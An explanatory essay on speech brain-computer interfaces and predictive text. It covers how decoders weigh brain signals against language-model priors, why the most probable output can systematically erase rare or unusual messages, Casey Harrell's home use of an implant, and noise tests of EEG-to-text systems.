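# AI that guesses a person's words: the ethics of replacing what someone meant with what they were likely to say

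## Which machines guess a person's words, and what are they trained to do?

Some AI systems turn a weak or incomplete signal from a person into the words that the person most probably intended. Dictation software does this with the sound of a voice, and a phone keyboard does it with the first few letters of a word. A speech brain-computer interface (speech BCI) records brain activity while someone attempts or imagines speech, and turns the recording into text or a synthetic voice. All of these systems raise ethical questions because they produce wording that the software ranked as likely, which may differ from what the person meant.

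Casey Harrell uses a speech BCI almost every day. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that cuts the brain off from the muscles, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 the neurosurgeon David Brandman placed 256 electrodes in the part of Harrell's brain that coordinates speaking, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026). When Harrell attempts a sentence, the electrodes record a noisy trace of the attempt. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), a neural network converts the recording every 80 milliseconds into probabilities for phonemes, the units of sound that make up English words. Other software searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for the most likely sequence given those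 sounds, and the words appear on a monitor while he is still trying to speak. Once he stops, the software re-evaluates the whole sentence and selects a final version, which a synthetic voice modelled on his own can then read aloud. Over nearly two years at home, he produced 183,060 sentences this way and rated 92% of them at least mostly correct.

### Decoding, suggestion and rewriting

Harrell's implant performs decoding, which means recovering the words a person is trying to produce from a noisy signal. Smartphone dictation is the everyday example. Harrell sees the result and can reject it in several ways. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes them screen by screen. When he has finished speaking, he selects a "Done" button or waits six seconds, then rates the sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. He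 can also open a correction screen, which offers other candidate sentences. If none of them is right, he can pick out a single word and look through replacements. In the paper's example, he changes "Hello how did you" to "Hello how are you".

Language software also generates those candidates and replacements, so choosing from them leads to another probable sentence. To get a word that isn't on any of the lists, he has to spell it out on an on-screen keyboard, which is slower. With the final version of the screen, each correction took him 62 seconds on average. Because the monitor displays words as the software decodes them, a visitor beside him can read a wrong sentence before he can reject it. A stricter design would hold everything back until the user confirms it, but *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a confirmation step takes time and can break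 up a conversational turn.

Other software suggests words, which the person can accept or ignore. Phone keyboards show suggestions in a strip above the keys, and some email programs suggest the end of a sentence. The writer sees each suggestion before it enters the text and can refuse it by continuing to type. However, they never find out what they would have written without the suggestions.

A rewriting model replaces text that a person has already written with its own version. *RE-AIMing Predictive Text* (Higgs, McCallum and colleagues, 2021) mentions a commercial writing assistant meant to influence grammar, spelling, style and tone, and people now ask chatbots to do the same to a whole email or essay. The writer could compare the two versions line by line, but a small change of meaning in one clause is probably easy to miss because the new version is complete and reads smoothly.

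After a rewrite, the original text still exists and anyone can compare the two versions, but there is no written original of the sentence Harrell intended. Card and colleagues say they had no independent way to check what he meant during free use at home, so they relied on his own ratings.

### What "most probable" means

A language model learns from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to sequences of words. The simplest kind counts how often short runs of words occur. Large language models use a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers and can take account of long passages. Peracha and colleagues report that in Harrell's system, a count-based model proposes word sequences and a large language model then rescores them.

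The model is trained to predict the next word in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its score depends on the probability it gave the actual one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the score. After enough text, the probabilities come close to how often people write those words in that kind of context.

T9, a typing system for devices with few keys, is a simple example of choosing words by probability. On an old phone keypad, the keys 3, 6 and 4 spell both "dog" and "fog". T9 listed the matching words in order of how often people use them. The most common word was the default, and the user accepted it by continuing to type. Kushler (1998), one of T9's inventors, wrote in *AAC Using a Reduced Keyboard* that the default was right 97% of the time.

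A brain-signal decoder weighs each candidate sentence by its likelihood and its prior. The likelihood is how well the sentence explains the recorded signal. The prior is how probable the sentence was before the decoder used the signal, and a language model usually supplies it. The "most probable" sentence is the one that scores highest when the decoder combines the two, but it can still be more likely wrong than right. If five candidates have chances of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the decoder displays the first, which has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong.

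Software scored on how often it guesses correctly does best by offering the most common wording. Suppose that of every hundred people who begin a message with "I am feeling", sixty continue with "good", thirty with "tired" and ten with "wistful". Software that always offers "good" is right sixty times. Software that offered each word as often as people use it would be right only 46 times (36 for "good", 9 for "tired" and 1 for "wistful"). A developer who wants the highest average score would therefore build the version that always offers "good", which gives the ten wistful people the wrong word every time.

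A well-trained language model accurately gives "wistful" a probability of ten per cent, but the word is lost when the software has to put a single word on the screen. A decoder with good evidence for the sounds of "wistful" can still choose it over words the language model rates as more likely. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word before the person has typed any of it has no such evidence. Chatbots and editing tools go through further training after the prediction stage, much of it on people's ratings of their answers, so the argument applies to them less directly.

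Harrell has noticed something similar. In written answers in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he says the decoder works much better with more context than on sentences of three words or fewer. He attributes most of the completely wrong sentences to "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". This is one user's impression, and there are other possible explanations. For example, someone searching for a word may hesitate or start again, which could itself confuse a decoder. But it is what we would expect if the software does worst when speakers are most particular about their words.

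### Counting errors

Researchers mostly report accuracy as word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that separate the output from the intended sentence, divided by the number of words intended. If someone means to say the ten-word sentence "please tell my daughter that I will call her tonight" and the screen shows "tomorrow" instead of "tonight", the one substitution gives a word error rate of 10%. If the screen shows "please tell daughter I will call her tonight", two words are missing and the rate is 20%. The second version keeps the intended meaning even though its error rate is twice as high.

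Word error rate counts wrong words without regard to what each word does in the sentence. We need a separate term, semantic accuracy, for how closely what the device says matches what the person wanted to say. Word error rate is still useful for comparing systems. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on Harrell's implant, compares the implant's rate of 2.7% with roughly 5% for automatic speech recognition of the kind used in smartphone dictation, and 1 to 2% for able speakers reading a paragraph aloud. But researchers can calculate the rate only if they know the intended words. In formal tests they know them because they ask the participant to repeat a sentence from a screen, which people seldom do at home.

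### From noisy channels to phone keyboards

The theory behind these machines dates from July 1948, when Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* described communication as the problem of reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message that someone selected at another. The theory covered noise in transmission and ways of shortening messages by using their statistical structure. English is redundant because some letters and words are much likelier than others in a given place, so a receiver that has the statistics can fill gaps. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. That was reasonable for a telegraph company, since the sender had already written the message down.

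Disabled typists were among the first people engineers used this redundancy to help. *Adaptive and predictive communication aid for the disabled*, by Arnott, Pickering and colleagues at Dundee University in the 1980s, described a typing aid that anticipated what its user intended and adapted to his or her vocabulary. Its successor, the Predictive Adaptive Lexicon, offered completions from a dictionary and automatically added any new word the user typed. According to *Adaptive and predictive techniques in a communication prosthesis* (Swiffin, Arnott and colleagues, 1987), it could cut the characters a person had to enter by more than half. *The Reactive Keyboard* (1989) went further and let people write by pointing into a menu of predicted text. *Adaptive Predictive Text Generation and the Reactive Keyboard* (1989), a thesis on the same device, explains that it speeds up writing by making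 likelier pieces of language faster to select. That is a large gain for someone who produces a few words a minute, but it also means that an unusual phrase takes more effort, relative to a usual one, than it did before.

T9 came out of the same work. InternetNews' *Tegic Lets Your Fingers Do The Talking Through the Internet* recounts that its maker, Tegic Communications, began with a plan for eyeglasses that would respond to eye movements, for people whose disabilities kept them from using a keyboard. The plan used the phone keypad as a compact layout, and phone makers wanted the software. Tech Monitor reported that the company expected T9 to ship on over 300 million handsets in 2004. Smartphones and popular email programs later made prediction a default feature for all users, disabled or not, and Higgs and colleagues complain that this happened with little research into how it affects the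 text people produce. Large language models followed, and more than a billion people now use AI.

### Likely, fluent, accepted, and still wrong

Card and colleagues print a few of Harrell's decoded sentences with his ratings. He marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one word wrong, but a listener could not tell from the sentence that it contains an error, or which word is wrong. He marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, which by his own rule means that about two thirds of the words are right.

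He had good reasons to accept such sentences without correcting them. In conversation the gist is often enough, and fixing one word can take longer than saying the next sentence. But the examples show that a sentence can be likely, fluent and accepted, and still not be what the person meant. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of speech BCIs, lists the trade-off between fluent output and faithfulness to the neural evidence among those that recur in the field.

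It is fair to compare these machines with what their users had before. In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell recalls that only "a tiny percentage" of what he wanted to express got through when an assistant had to translate for him. In *Making my voice and owning its future*, Preece, who uses augmentative and alternative communication (AAC, tools for people who cannot rely on natural speech), describes 36 years of depending on people who interpreted his speech and gestures and often changed his words. When he swore, the person speaking for him might make it more polite.

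Preece's complaint isn't quite that the words were wrong. A listener would still have learned that he was angry with somebody, and roughly why. The trouble is that the words were no longer his. Ownership, in this sense, is the relation a speaker has to words that he or she would endorse as representing him or her, whoever or whatever produced them. Word error rate can't settle it. A count of errors would treat a censored swear word and a misheard preposition alike, and a person might happily endorse a phrase that came from a machine in the first place. (Harrell's system has a profanity filter as well, but he can switch it off.)

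Wrong words and borrowed words are problems for an individual speaker. Homogenisation, in which different people's texts become more alike, can be seen only by comparing many writers. If ten thousand people accept the same friendly opening for an email, their emails become more alike, even if each person means it and is glad of the saved time. Higgs and colleagues raise as a research question whether predictive text reinforces social norms at this scale and slowly makes minority languages less visible.

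Progress on one of these problems may not help with the others. Some of the decoder's errors are very unusual sentences, such as one Harrell marked incorrect that asks for access to "the premium waters for the anna doll". A stronger language model would probably produce fewer sentences like that by relying on what people usually say, but where the signal is weak, this could also lead it to produce the same phrases for different speakers.

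## How does a decoder choose a sentence, and when does it overrule the signal?

For each sentence, a decoder runs a calculation that determines how far it relies on what people usually say. Casey Harrell's implant is a good example because its developers have described each stage of the calculation.

### From electrodes to candidate sentences

Harrell's 256 electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby brain cells. According to Card and colleagues, the software takes two measurements from each electrode every 20 milliseconds, for a total of 512. The first is how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which is a rough count of cells firing. The second is the power of the signal in the frequency band where firing shows up.

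Every 80 milliseconds, the phoneme network turns the latest numbers into 41 probabilities, one for each of the 39 phonemes of American English, one for silence and one for a "blank", which means no new sound. The blank is there because nobody knows exactly when Harrell attempts each sound. The network trains on recordings paired with sentences, without timings, so the training procedure adds up the probability of every way of spreading a sentence's phonemes over its recording. If Harrell attempts the word "see", the most likely outputs in successive steps might be S, S, blank, EE, EE. Merging the repeats and dropping the blank leaves S-EE.

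Two similar sounds often have nearly equal probabilities, so the software doesn't commit to one sound at each step. It passes all the probabilities to the count-based language model, which engineers call an n-gram model. *LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of the software that the developers released to other researchers along with some of Harrell's recordings. That version uses a 5-gram model, which bases each word's probability on the four words before it.

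A vocabulary of 125,000 words allows more than 15 billion two-word sequences, so the software can't score every possible sentence. Instead, it uses a method called beam search, which builds sentences from left to right. At each step it extends its partial sentences with every sound that could continue a word in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

At this stage, the decoder makes some choices using only the language model. "There" and "they're" have the same phonemes, so the brain recording can't be used to tell them apart. Feghhi and colleagues point out that "there" is the more likely word, so a search that chose each word immediately could never produce "They're happy". Their decoder keeps both spellings until later words favour one.

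When Harrell finishes speaking, the software runs the phoneme network over the whole attempt again and repeats the search with a fuller n-gram model. The released version then sends the 100 best candidates to OPT 6.7B, a large language model with 6.7 billion adjustable numbers, which scores each one. The software combines that score with those of the n-gram model and the phoneme network. Peracha and colleagues report that the system in Harrell's home also uses OPT 6.7B and runs entirely on local computers. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark ’24* (2024), an account of a competition between speech decoders, describes the same two stages for recordings from another participant.

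With the current network, this last pass takes a median of about 1.8 seconds. Nearly all of that is language modelling, since the phoneme network needs less than a tenth of a second. The last pass can rank the candidates differently from the live search, so the sentence Harrell has been watching on the monitor may change after he stops speaking.

Here OPT only re-ranks the sentences that the n-gram search has kept, without adding words. If the search has already dropped the right sentence, a better language model at the end can't recover it. Feghhi and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. Their decoder applies a large language model every 1.25 seconds during the search on Harrell's recordings. When they applied it only at the end, the word error rate on a validation set rose from 6.4% to 8.3%. But their n-gram model is much smaller than the original, so it probably drops more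 good candidates.

They also tested generative error correction, which gives the language model much more freedom. They trained the phoneme network ten times from different random starting points and collected the ten resulting sentences. A large language model that they had trained for this task then wrote the sentence the speaker had probably attempted, and it could use words that appeared in none of the ten. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* distinguishes between text that identifies one of several candidates, a verbatim transcript, and a reconstruction of meaning. All three look the same on a screen, so generative error correction can move from transcript towards reconstruction without any visible sign.

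### The rule and its weight

Apart from that last technique, these decoders choose by versions of one rule. Call the recorded signal X and a candidate sentence W. The decoder selects the W with the highest value of

**log P(X | W) + λ log P(W)**

P(X | W) is the likelihood of the sentence and P(W) is its prior. The language-model weight, λ (lambda), sets how strongly the prior counts.

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, under which a sentence's probability given the signal is proportional to its likelihood times its prior. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition without changing which sentence ranks first. At λ = 1 the rule is exactly Bayes' theorem and, if both models are accurate, selects the sentence the speaker most probably meant. At λ = 0 the decoder ignores the prior and uses only the signal.

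Neither model is accurate enough for engineers to simply set λ at 1. Successive outputs of the phoneme network draw on overlapping stretches of brain activity. The older network in Harrell's system used the last 280 milliseconds of data for each output, so a single moment of activity affected three or four outputs in a row. Adding up these outputs as if they were independent exaggerates the strength of the signal, which is a reason to give the prior more weight. But the network was also trained on real sentences, so its output probably already reflects, to some extent, which sounds are common. The language model would then count that information a second time, which is a reason to give the prior less weight.

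The right balance is hard to work out from theory, so engineers usually find it by trial. *Decoding the decoder* (Olak, Boccato and Ferrante, 2026) combines two measures of how well a candidate fits the brain signal with a language-model score, and tunes the proportions on recordings set aside for the purpose. Feghhi and colleagues weight the phoneme network, the n-gram model and the large language model separately. They also add a bonus for each word. Without it, the rule would tend to favour short sentences, because every extra word multiplies the prior by another fraction.

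The outcome of this tuning depends on how the engineers score the results. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark ’24* describes a competition that measured performance by word error rate on 1,200 private sentences. By that measure, a change of weight that fixed one word in each of a hundred ordinary sentences and spoiled one word in each of twenty unusual ones would count as a clear improvement.

### A rare word against a common one

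Suppose that a speaker wants to say "my brother was a sculler", meaning a rower, and that the vocabulary includes the word. "Sculler" and "scholar" differ only in their first vowel. The signal favours "sculler" by 3 to 1, so its likelihood is three times as high. The language model favours "scholar" by 10 to 1, because people mention scholars far more often. With natural logarithms, the lead of "sculler" over "scholar" is

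log 3 − λ log 10 = 1.10 − 2.30λ

At λ = 1 the lead is −1.20, and the screen shows "scholar". At λ = 0.3 the lead is 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, and the screen shows the intended word. The lead is zero at λ = 1.10 / 2.30, or about 0.48, and above that value the screen shows "scholar".

The weight λ acts as an exponent on the prior, so prior odds of 10 to 1 become 10^λ to 1. At λ = 0.3 they are about 2 to 1, too low to outweigh the signal's opposing odds of 3 to 1, so the decoder follows the signal. At λ = 0.48 they are about 3 to 1, which roughly balances the signal.

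A low weight can cause more errors. If both models are accurate, the chance that someone who produced this signal meant "scholar" is 10 in 13, or 77%. Out of thirteen speakers whose attempts at this sentence give the same reading, on average ten meant "scholar" and three meant "sculler". With a weight of 0.3, the decoder chooses "sculler" for all thirteen and is wrong for ten of them. When the prior outweighs the signal here, it is usually correcting an error in the signal, but the decoder cannot tell which speakers meant "sculler".

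In this example, the output changes abruptly, from "sculler" at λ = 0.47 to "scholar" at λ = 0.49. Tanimura, in a Stanford student project on rescoring candidate sentences, likewise notes that small adjustments to unconstrained weights can drastically reorder the candidates. A speaker would see only that a word that used to appear correctly is now wrong.

### The most accurate rule can block a message completely

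A person who can't speak answers the same question every evening. On 80% of evenings they mean "I'm comfortable", and on 20% they mean "I'm in pain". The signal points to the right message 70% of the time, whichever one they mean.

The person means A on 80 of 100 evenings. The signal points to A on 56 of those and wrongly to B on 24. The person means B on the other 20 evenings, and the signal points to B on 14 of those and wrongly to A on 6.

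A decoder that follows only the signal is right on 56 + 14 = 70 evenings. It chooses message B on 14 of the 20 evenings when the person means it, which is 70%.

If the decoder chooses the most probable message, it displays A every evening, whatever the signal. The signal points to A on 62 evenings, and the person means A on 56 of them. It points to B on the other 38, but the person means A on 24 of those and B on only 14, so A is still more probable, at 63%. The decoder is therefore right on 80 of the 100 evenings, but it never displays B, even on the 20 evenings when the person means it.

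A decoder could also sample, which means picking a message at random in proportion to its posterior, the probability it has once the signal is taken into account. When the signal points to A, the posterior is 56/62 for A and 6/62 for B. When it points to B, the posterior is 24/38 for A and 14/38 for B. The expected number of correct evenings is

56 × 56/62 + 6 × 6/62 + 24 × 24/38 + 14 × 14/38 = 50.6 + 0.6 + 15.2 + 5.2 ≈ 71.5

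For B, 6 × 6/62 + 14 × 14/38 comes to about 5.7 of the 20 evenings, so the decoder chooses B about 29% of the time when the person means it.

| How the decoder chooses | Correct evenings out of 100 | B gets through when meant | Evenings on which B appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the signal | 70 | 70% | 38 |
| Displays the most probable message | 80 | 0% | 0 |
| Samples from the posterior | 71.5 | 29% | 20 |

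Sampling produces the complaint, B, on 20 evenings out of 100, which is as often as the person means it, but on about 14 of those 20 evenings the person meant A. Someone who cares about B being said when it is meant would do much better to follow the signal, and would lose only 1.5 correct evenings in 100.

In this example too, raising the language-model weight λ switches the decoder from following the signal every time to always displaying A, with no compromise in between. When the signal points to B, it favours B by 7 to 3, and the prior favours A by 4 to 1, so the switch happens at λ = log(7/3) / log 4, or about 0.61.

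No rule can be right on more than 80 evenings with these numbers. A decoder can therefore have the best possible average accuracy while making all its errors on the less common message. A developer who compared only the overall scores would see accuracy rise from 70% to 80% and would have no reason to suspect that the decoder had stopped producing one of the messages. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) includes bias among the questions that language models raise even as they reduce errors, along with who controls the output and "who said what".

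Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally. On the 38 evenings when the signal points to B, displaying A misses 14 real complaints of pain, while displaying B raises 24 false alarms. B is the better choice if a missed complaint is more than about 1.7 times (24/14) as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably say it is, since a carer can clear up a false alarm by asking again. The decoding rule has no term for how much a mistake matters. A developer could add one, but would have to decide in advance which messages are important.

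### When the signal wins

These examples use weak signals, and the result changes when the signal improves. Suppose the signal points to the right message 90% of the time. It points to B on 18 of the 20 evenings when the person means B, and on 8 of the 80 when they mean A. B is therefore the more probable message when the signal points to it, by 18 to 8, so the decoder displays B. Each message is now displayed correctly 90% of the time. The decoder begins to display B when the signal's reliability rises above 80%, the point at which the signal's odds of 4 to 1 equal those of the prior.

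A spoken sentence also gives the decoder many pieces of evidence. Suppose a rare word differs from the most similar common word in five sounds, and the signal favours the rare word by 3 to 1 on each. If the errors are independent, the combined odds are 3⁵, or 243 to 1, which outweighs a prior of 100 to 1 against the rare word at λ = 1. "Hippopotamus" is fairly rare, but no common word sounds much like it, so the decoder should recognise it even in a poor recording. "Sculler" is at risk because only one vowel separates it from a much more common word.

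So this kind of error is most likely for speakers with weak signals who want a rare word that is easily mistaken for a common one. The prior has less to overturn when the signal is strong, and Harrell's system gets more than 99% of words right when he voices prompted sentences. With a weaker signal, the decoder relies more on the language model. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, adding a 3-gram model raised the share of correct Mandarin characters from 61.5% to 73.1%. That helps the speaker, but the average doesn't show whether accuracy improved for unusual characters.

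A decoder can't choose a word with a prior probability of zero, however strong the signal. Feghhi and colleagues' decoder gives a score of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, to any string of sounds that can't continue a word in its vocabulary. If a family nickname isn't in that vocabulary, the decoder will output some other word no matter how clearly the speaker attempts the nickname, unless they can spell it out.

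### How recent conversation changes the prior

The prior in the "sculler" example was fixed at 10 to 1, but a language model's probabilities depend on the words around the gap. "Sculler" is much more common in conversations about rowing than in English as a whole. According to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor*, Harrell's system has used such context since day 361 after the implant. The software gives the language model his recently decoded sentences along with the current candidates, to help it select the one that fits best.

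Suppose the speaker's previous sentence was "he was out on the river at five every morning". If the model now favours "scholar" by only 2 to 1, the signal's 3 to 1 preference for "sculler" outweighs it, and the decoder chooses "sculler" even at λ = 1. If the model now favours "sculler", it agrees with the signal. In both cases the n-gram search must already have kept a candidate containing "sculler", because the decoder uses the recent sentences only at the later stage.

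Tanimura reports that conversational context makes decoding more accurate, but that long histories require a lot of computation with a model such as OPT 6.7B. The project therefore looks at summarising the context. Delay is a practical concern for Harrell too. Even with the faster network, sentences of 20 words or more took a median of about 5.2 seconds to finalise, compared with 1.2 seconds for shorter ones.

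Context may also explain some of the variation in Harrell's results. Card and colleagues observed that accuracy depended on fatigue, speaking rate, sentence length and topic. Fatigue and speaking rate probably affect accuracy mainly through the signal. Topic is more likely to affect it through the prior, since a language model predicts some subjects better than others. Training the model on the speaker's own past sentences would change the prior in a similar way.

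Recent conversation helps a decoder recognise rare words on the current topic, but using it carries two risks. The first is that the context consists of what the software decoded, which may differ from what the speaker meant. If "scholar" appeared by mistake and the speaker let it pass, the decoder will favour words about universities in the next sentence about the brother. The second is that context makes it harder to change the subject. If someone breaks off a chat about rowing to say that their breathing mask has slipped, the decoder gives those ordinary words a lower probability than it would have without the earlier conversation.

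## How much of a decoded sentence comes from the person?

When a decoder displays the right sentence, the brain signal may have been clear, or the language model may have filled in what a vague signal left out. Researchers can separate the two by running the decoder without its language model. Moses, Metzger and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria*, did this with a man who had lost his speech to a brain-stem stroke. He attempted sentences made from a set of 50 words while electrodes on the surface of his brain recorded its activity. The median word error rate was 60.5% with the signal alone and 25.6% with the language model added. Random sentences that the language model generated without any brain signal had an error rate of 92.1% when scored against the sentences he was attempting.

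The language model alone got about 8 words in 100 right, the signal alone about 40, and the two together about 74. The combined figure is well above 48, the sum of the other two, because each source makes the other more useful. A signal that narrows a word down to two candidates still produces many errors by itself, but it is enough if the language model can rule one of them out. So we can't attribute a fixed percentage of a sentence to the person and the rest to the software. Researchers can measure how the output changes when the signal is weaker or missing.

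By 2023 error rates were about the same, but the vocabularies were far larger. Willett and colleagues' *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported an error rate of about 24% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and Metzger and colleagues' *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* reported about 25% with roughly a thousand words. A year later, the first results from Casey Harrell's implant showed an error rate below 5% with 125,000 words. These studies involved different people, electrodes and test sentences, so the improvement probably has several causes.

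### Harrell's sentences at home

All of those figures come from prompted sentences. The best evidence about ordinary conversation is Card and colleagues' record of Harrell's use at home. He used the implant on 444 of 653 days, for more than 3,800 hours in total, and averaged 56 words a minute. Before that, he communicated at about 7 words a minute through an expert interpreter and 6 with a head-operated mouse.

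Harrell rated 92% of his 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct, but that figure includes sentences he corrected himself. The decoder got 53.3% completely right. He corrected another 12.9% on the screen and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. He marked the remaining 8%, about 14,000 sentences, as incorrect.

NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), a summary by the US health research agency that helped fund the work, lists 79% of sentences as correct or mostly correct and counts the 13% that were corrected separately. The 79% figure probably understates the decoder's accuracy. In their replies to reviewers, published in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers report that the corrected sentences averaged 10.5 words and that Harrell changed 1.3 of them on average, so most would have counted as mostly correct without repair. The repairs matter more for the share of perfect sentences,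 which is 66% with them and 53% without.

"Mostly correct" is a loose category. Under Harrell's two-thirds rule, a sentence of average length, just under 11 words, could pass with three words wrong. He adds in Card and colleagues' supplement that sentences in this category with more than ten words are usually 85 to 95% right. He was much stricter about "correct" because the researchers had told him to reject a sentence that said "cat" when he meant "cats".

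In the formal tests, the decoder got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute when Harrell voiced the prompted sentences, and 96.5% at about 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently. At home he gradually switched to silent speech because it tired him less. The researchers suspect that he moves his mouth and tongue more strongly and precisely when he uses his voice, which would give a clearer signal. If they are right, switching to silent speech gave him more speed and comfort but weakened the signal, so the decoder had to rely more on the language model. That seems a sensible choice for someone who talks through the device for hours at a time.

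Home use was less accurate than the tests. If every word had a 96.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 68% of average-length sentences would be perfect (0.965 to the power of 10.7). At home, the decoder got 53% of sentences completely right. The calculation is crude, but its main simplifications understate the gap. It ignores that errors tend to cluster in a few sentences and that sentence lengths vary, both of which should raise the share of perfect sentences. Fatigue and faster speech probably explain part of the difference, and for most of the period he used the older, less accurate phoneme network. His own sentences may also be harder to predict than the prompts, but nobody can check this directly without knowing what he meant.

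### What Harrell's remarks can show

Harrell's remarks about very short sentences and his search for the exact right word, mentioned earlier, both fit what we know about priors.

He is also the only person who knows what he was trying to say, so he could notice a pattern that no one could see from the transcripts. But his remark is about failures, and a long struggle to produce one word is easier to remember than a rare word that appears at the first attempt. To know whether being particular causes errors, we would need to know how often the decoder succeeds when he is being particular, and Card and colleagues have no count of that.

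Another of his answers in the supplement points to a different cause. He says the sentences he doesn't bother to correct are usually ones where the number of phonemes is obviously wrong, and the decoder will "get off track" and ruin everything that follows. That sounds more like a failure to read the signal than a language model replacing a rare word with a common one. Both explanations could be true, even of the same sentence. A fairly simple experiment to help separate them would have Harrell repeat pairs of prompted sentences that differ in a single word, rare in one version and common in the other. The two words would be matched for length and difficulty of pronunciation.

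After the researchers installed a new phoneme network, he reported that more of the "hard to decode words" came out right. This is some evidence that the signal matters, since a network that decodes the sounds more accurately should have this effect.

### Better sentences from the same brain recordings

Willett and colleagues released their recordings from another participant with ALS, and other teams have since built decoders for the same data. Each system's accuracy on sounds can therefore be compared with its accuracy on words. Phoneme error rate measures mistakes in the sounds, as word error rate does for words. Olak and colleagues argue that phoneme error rate is the more direct measure of what a decoder gets from the brain, because word error rate also reflects the language model's corrections. They compare their 2026 decoder with Willett and colleagues' original and with a 2025 system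 by Li and colleagues.

| Decoder | Phoneme error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| Olak and colleagues, 2026 | 14.3% | 19.4% |

From the first system to the second, phoneme errors fell by less than a quarter, while word errors fell by two thirds. The 2026 decoder identifies sounds most accurately of the three but makes the most word errors. The comparison is loose because the teams tested their systems under different conditions, and Li and colleagues also combined the outputs of several models. Still, much of the improvement in words seems to come from steps after the software has read the brain signal, though a speaker would notice only that more sentences were right.

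Phoneme error rate doesn't reflect only the person's contribution either. Olak and colleagues' decoder predicts each phoneme partly from the ones before it, so it has learned something about which sounds usually follow each other in English.

Their most useful experiment for this question compared ways of choosing among candidate sentences. When the decoder took its most likely option at each step, the word error rate was 25.6%. The team then generated many candidates for each sentence. Selecting the one that a language model rated most plausible, without checking it against the signal, raised the error rate to 27.2%. Selecting by fit with the phonemes lowered it to about 23%, and combining the scores lowered it to 19.4%. The language model's ratings therefore reduced errors only when they were combined with evidence from the phonemes.

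Olak and colleagues also print some of the errors. "Just way in the back" became "Just why in the back?", "Special rules for employment cases" became "Paces for employment taxes", and "Fifty nine kilometers per gallon" became "Fifteen nine automobiles for gallon". They observe that such mistakes often keep the rhythm of the sentence but change its meaning. We would expect this from a decoder that has good but incomplete evidence about sounds. The wrong sentence still contains traces of what the person tried to say, and a listener who knows the topic might be able to work it out.

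Some errors fit the sentence but sound nothing like the intended word. For example, "Sometimes they're not very open" was decoded as "Sometimes they're not very hard". Such an error is probably more troublesome for the speaker, because the listener has no odd word to ask about and no similar sound to help them work out the original.

### Sentences from a sleeping speaker

Harrell's decoder has sometimes produced sentences while he was asleep. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* asks whether a figure caption really means this, and the researchers confirm that it does. When the decoder was left on, it occasionally detected speech that wasn't there and displayed nonsense.

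They used the eye tracker to estimate how often this happened, and counted 3,714 "sentences" from periods when he was very tired or asleep, against 139,364 when he was alert. The count is approximate because they assumed he was asleep or nearly so if the tracker had found no gaze for two minutes, and Harrell says he sometimes moves his chair out of the tracker's range. But the software can certainly produce words when the person isn't trying to say anything.

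The same analysis measures the language software's influence on a single sentence. The researchers counted how many changes it would take to turn the phonemes the neural network decoded from the brain signal into the phonemes of the final sentence. If the network decodes S-EE, the difference is zero when the screen shows "see", but several phonemes when it shows "sea lion", because the language software has added the rest. On the day they show as an example, the difference tended to be larger when the brain signal was weaker.

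They treat a large difference as a sign of poor decoding. The difference is also a reasonable measure of how far the final sentence departs from the signal, although a departure can be an improvement, as when the language model corrects a sound that the network misread.

### Testing a decoder with noise

Researchers can run a noise test, in which they feed a decoder random numbers in place of the brain signal and score its output as usual. If the score stays the same, the decoder wasn't using the signal.

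Systems presented as turning electroencephalography (EEG) into text have had trouble with this test. EEG records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, so it needs no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal and muscle movements interfere with it. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined a well-known design that connects an EEG reader to a language model that could already write fluent English. Volunteers read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while their EEG was recorded, and the system had to reproduce what each person was reading.

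The researchers trained some copies of the system on real EEG and others on random numbers, then tested each copy on both. They measured overlap with the correct text using BLEU, a standard score from machine translation. With one of the language models, the copy trained and tested on EEG scored 39.3% for matching single words, while the copy trained and tested on random numbers scored 39.7%.

A system with no information could score that well because of a practice called teacher forcing. The system produces a sentence one word at a time, and teacher forcing gives it the correct previous words before each guess. Given "The US president", a language model can guess "Washington" without any brain recording. Teacher forcing is a normal way to train a language model, but in real use nobody can supply the correct previous words, because only the speaker knows them.

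Without teacher forcing, the scores fell to about 14% for both EEG and noise, and word error rates rose above 100%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. The output was still fluent, so someone who saw only the screen would have no reason to think that either system was broken. For a sentence about a film that was neither good nor terrible, the system trained on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The noise version produced a sentence about a man who studied at the University of Virginia.

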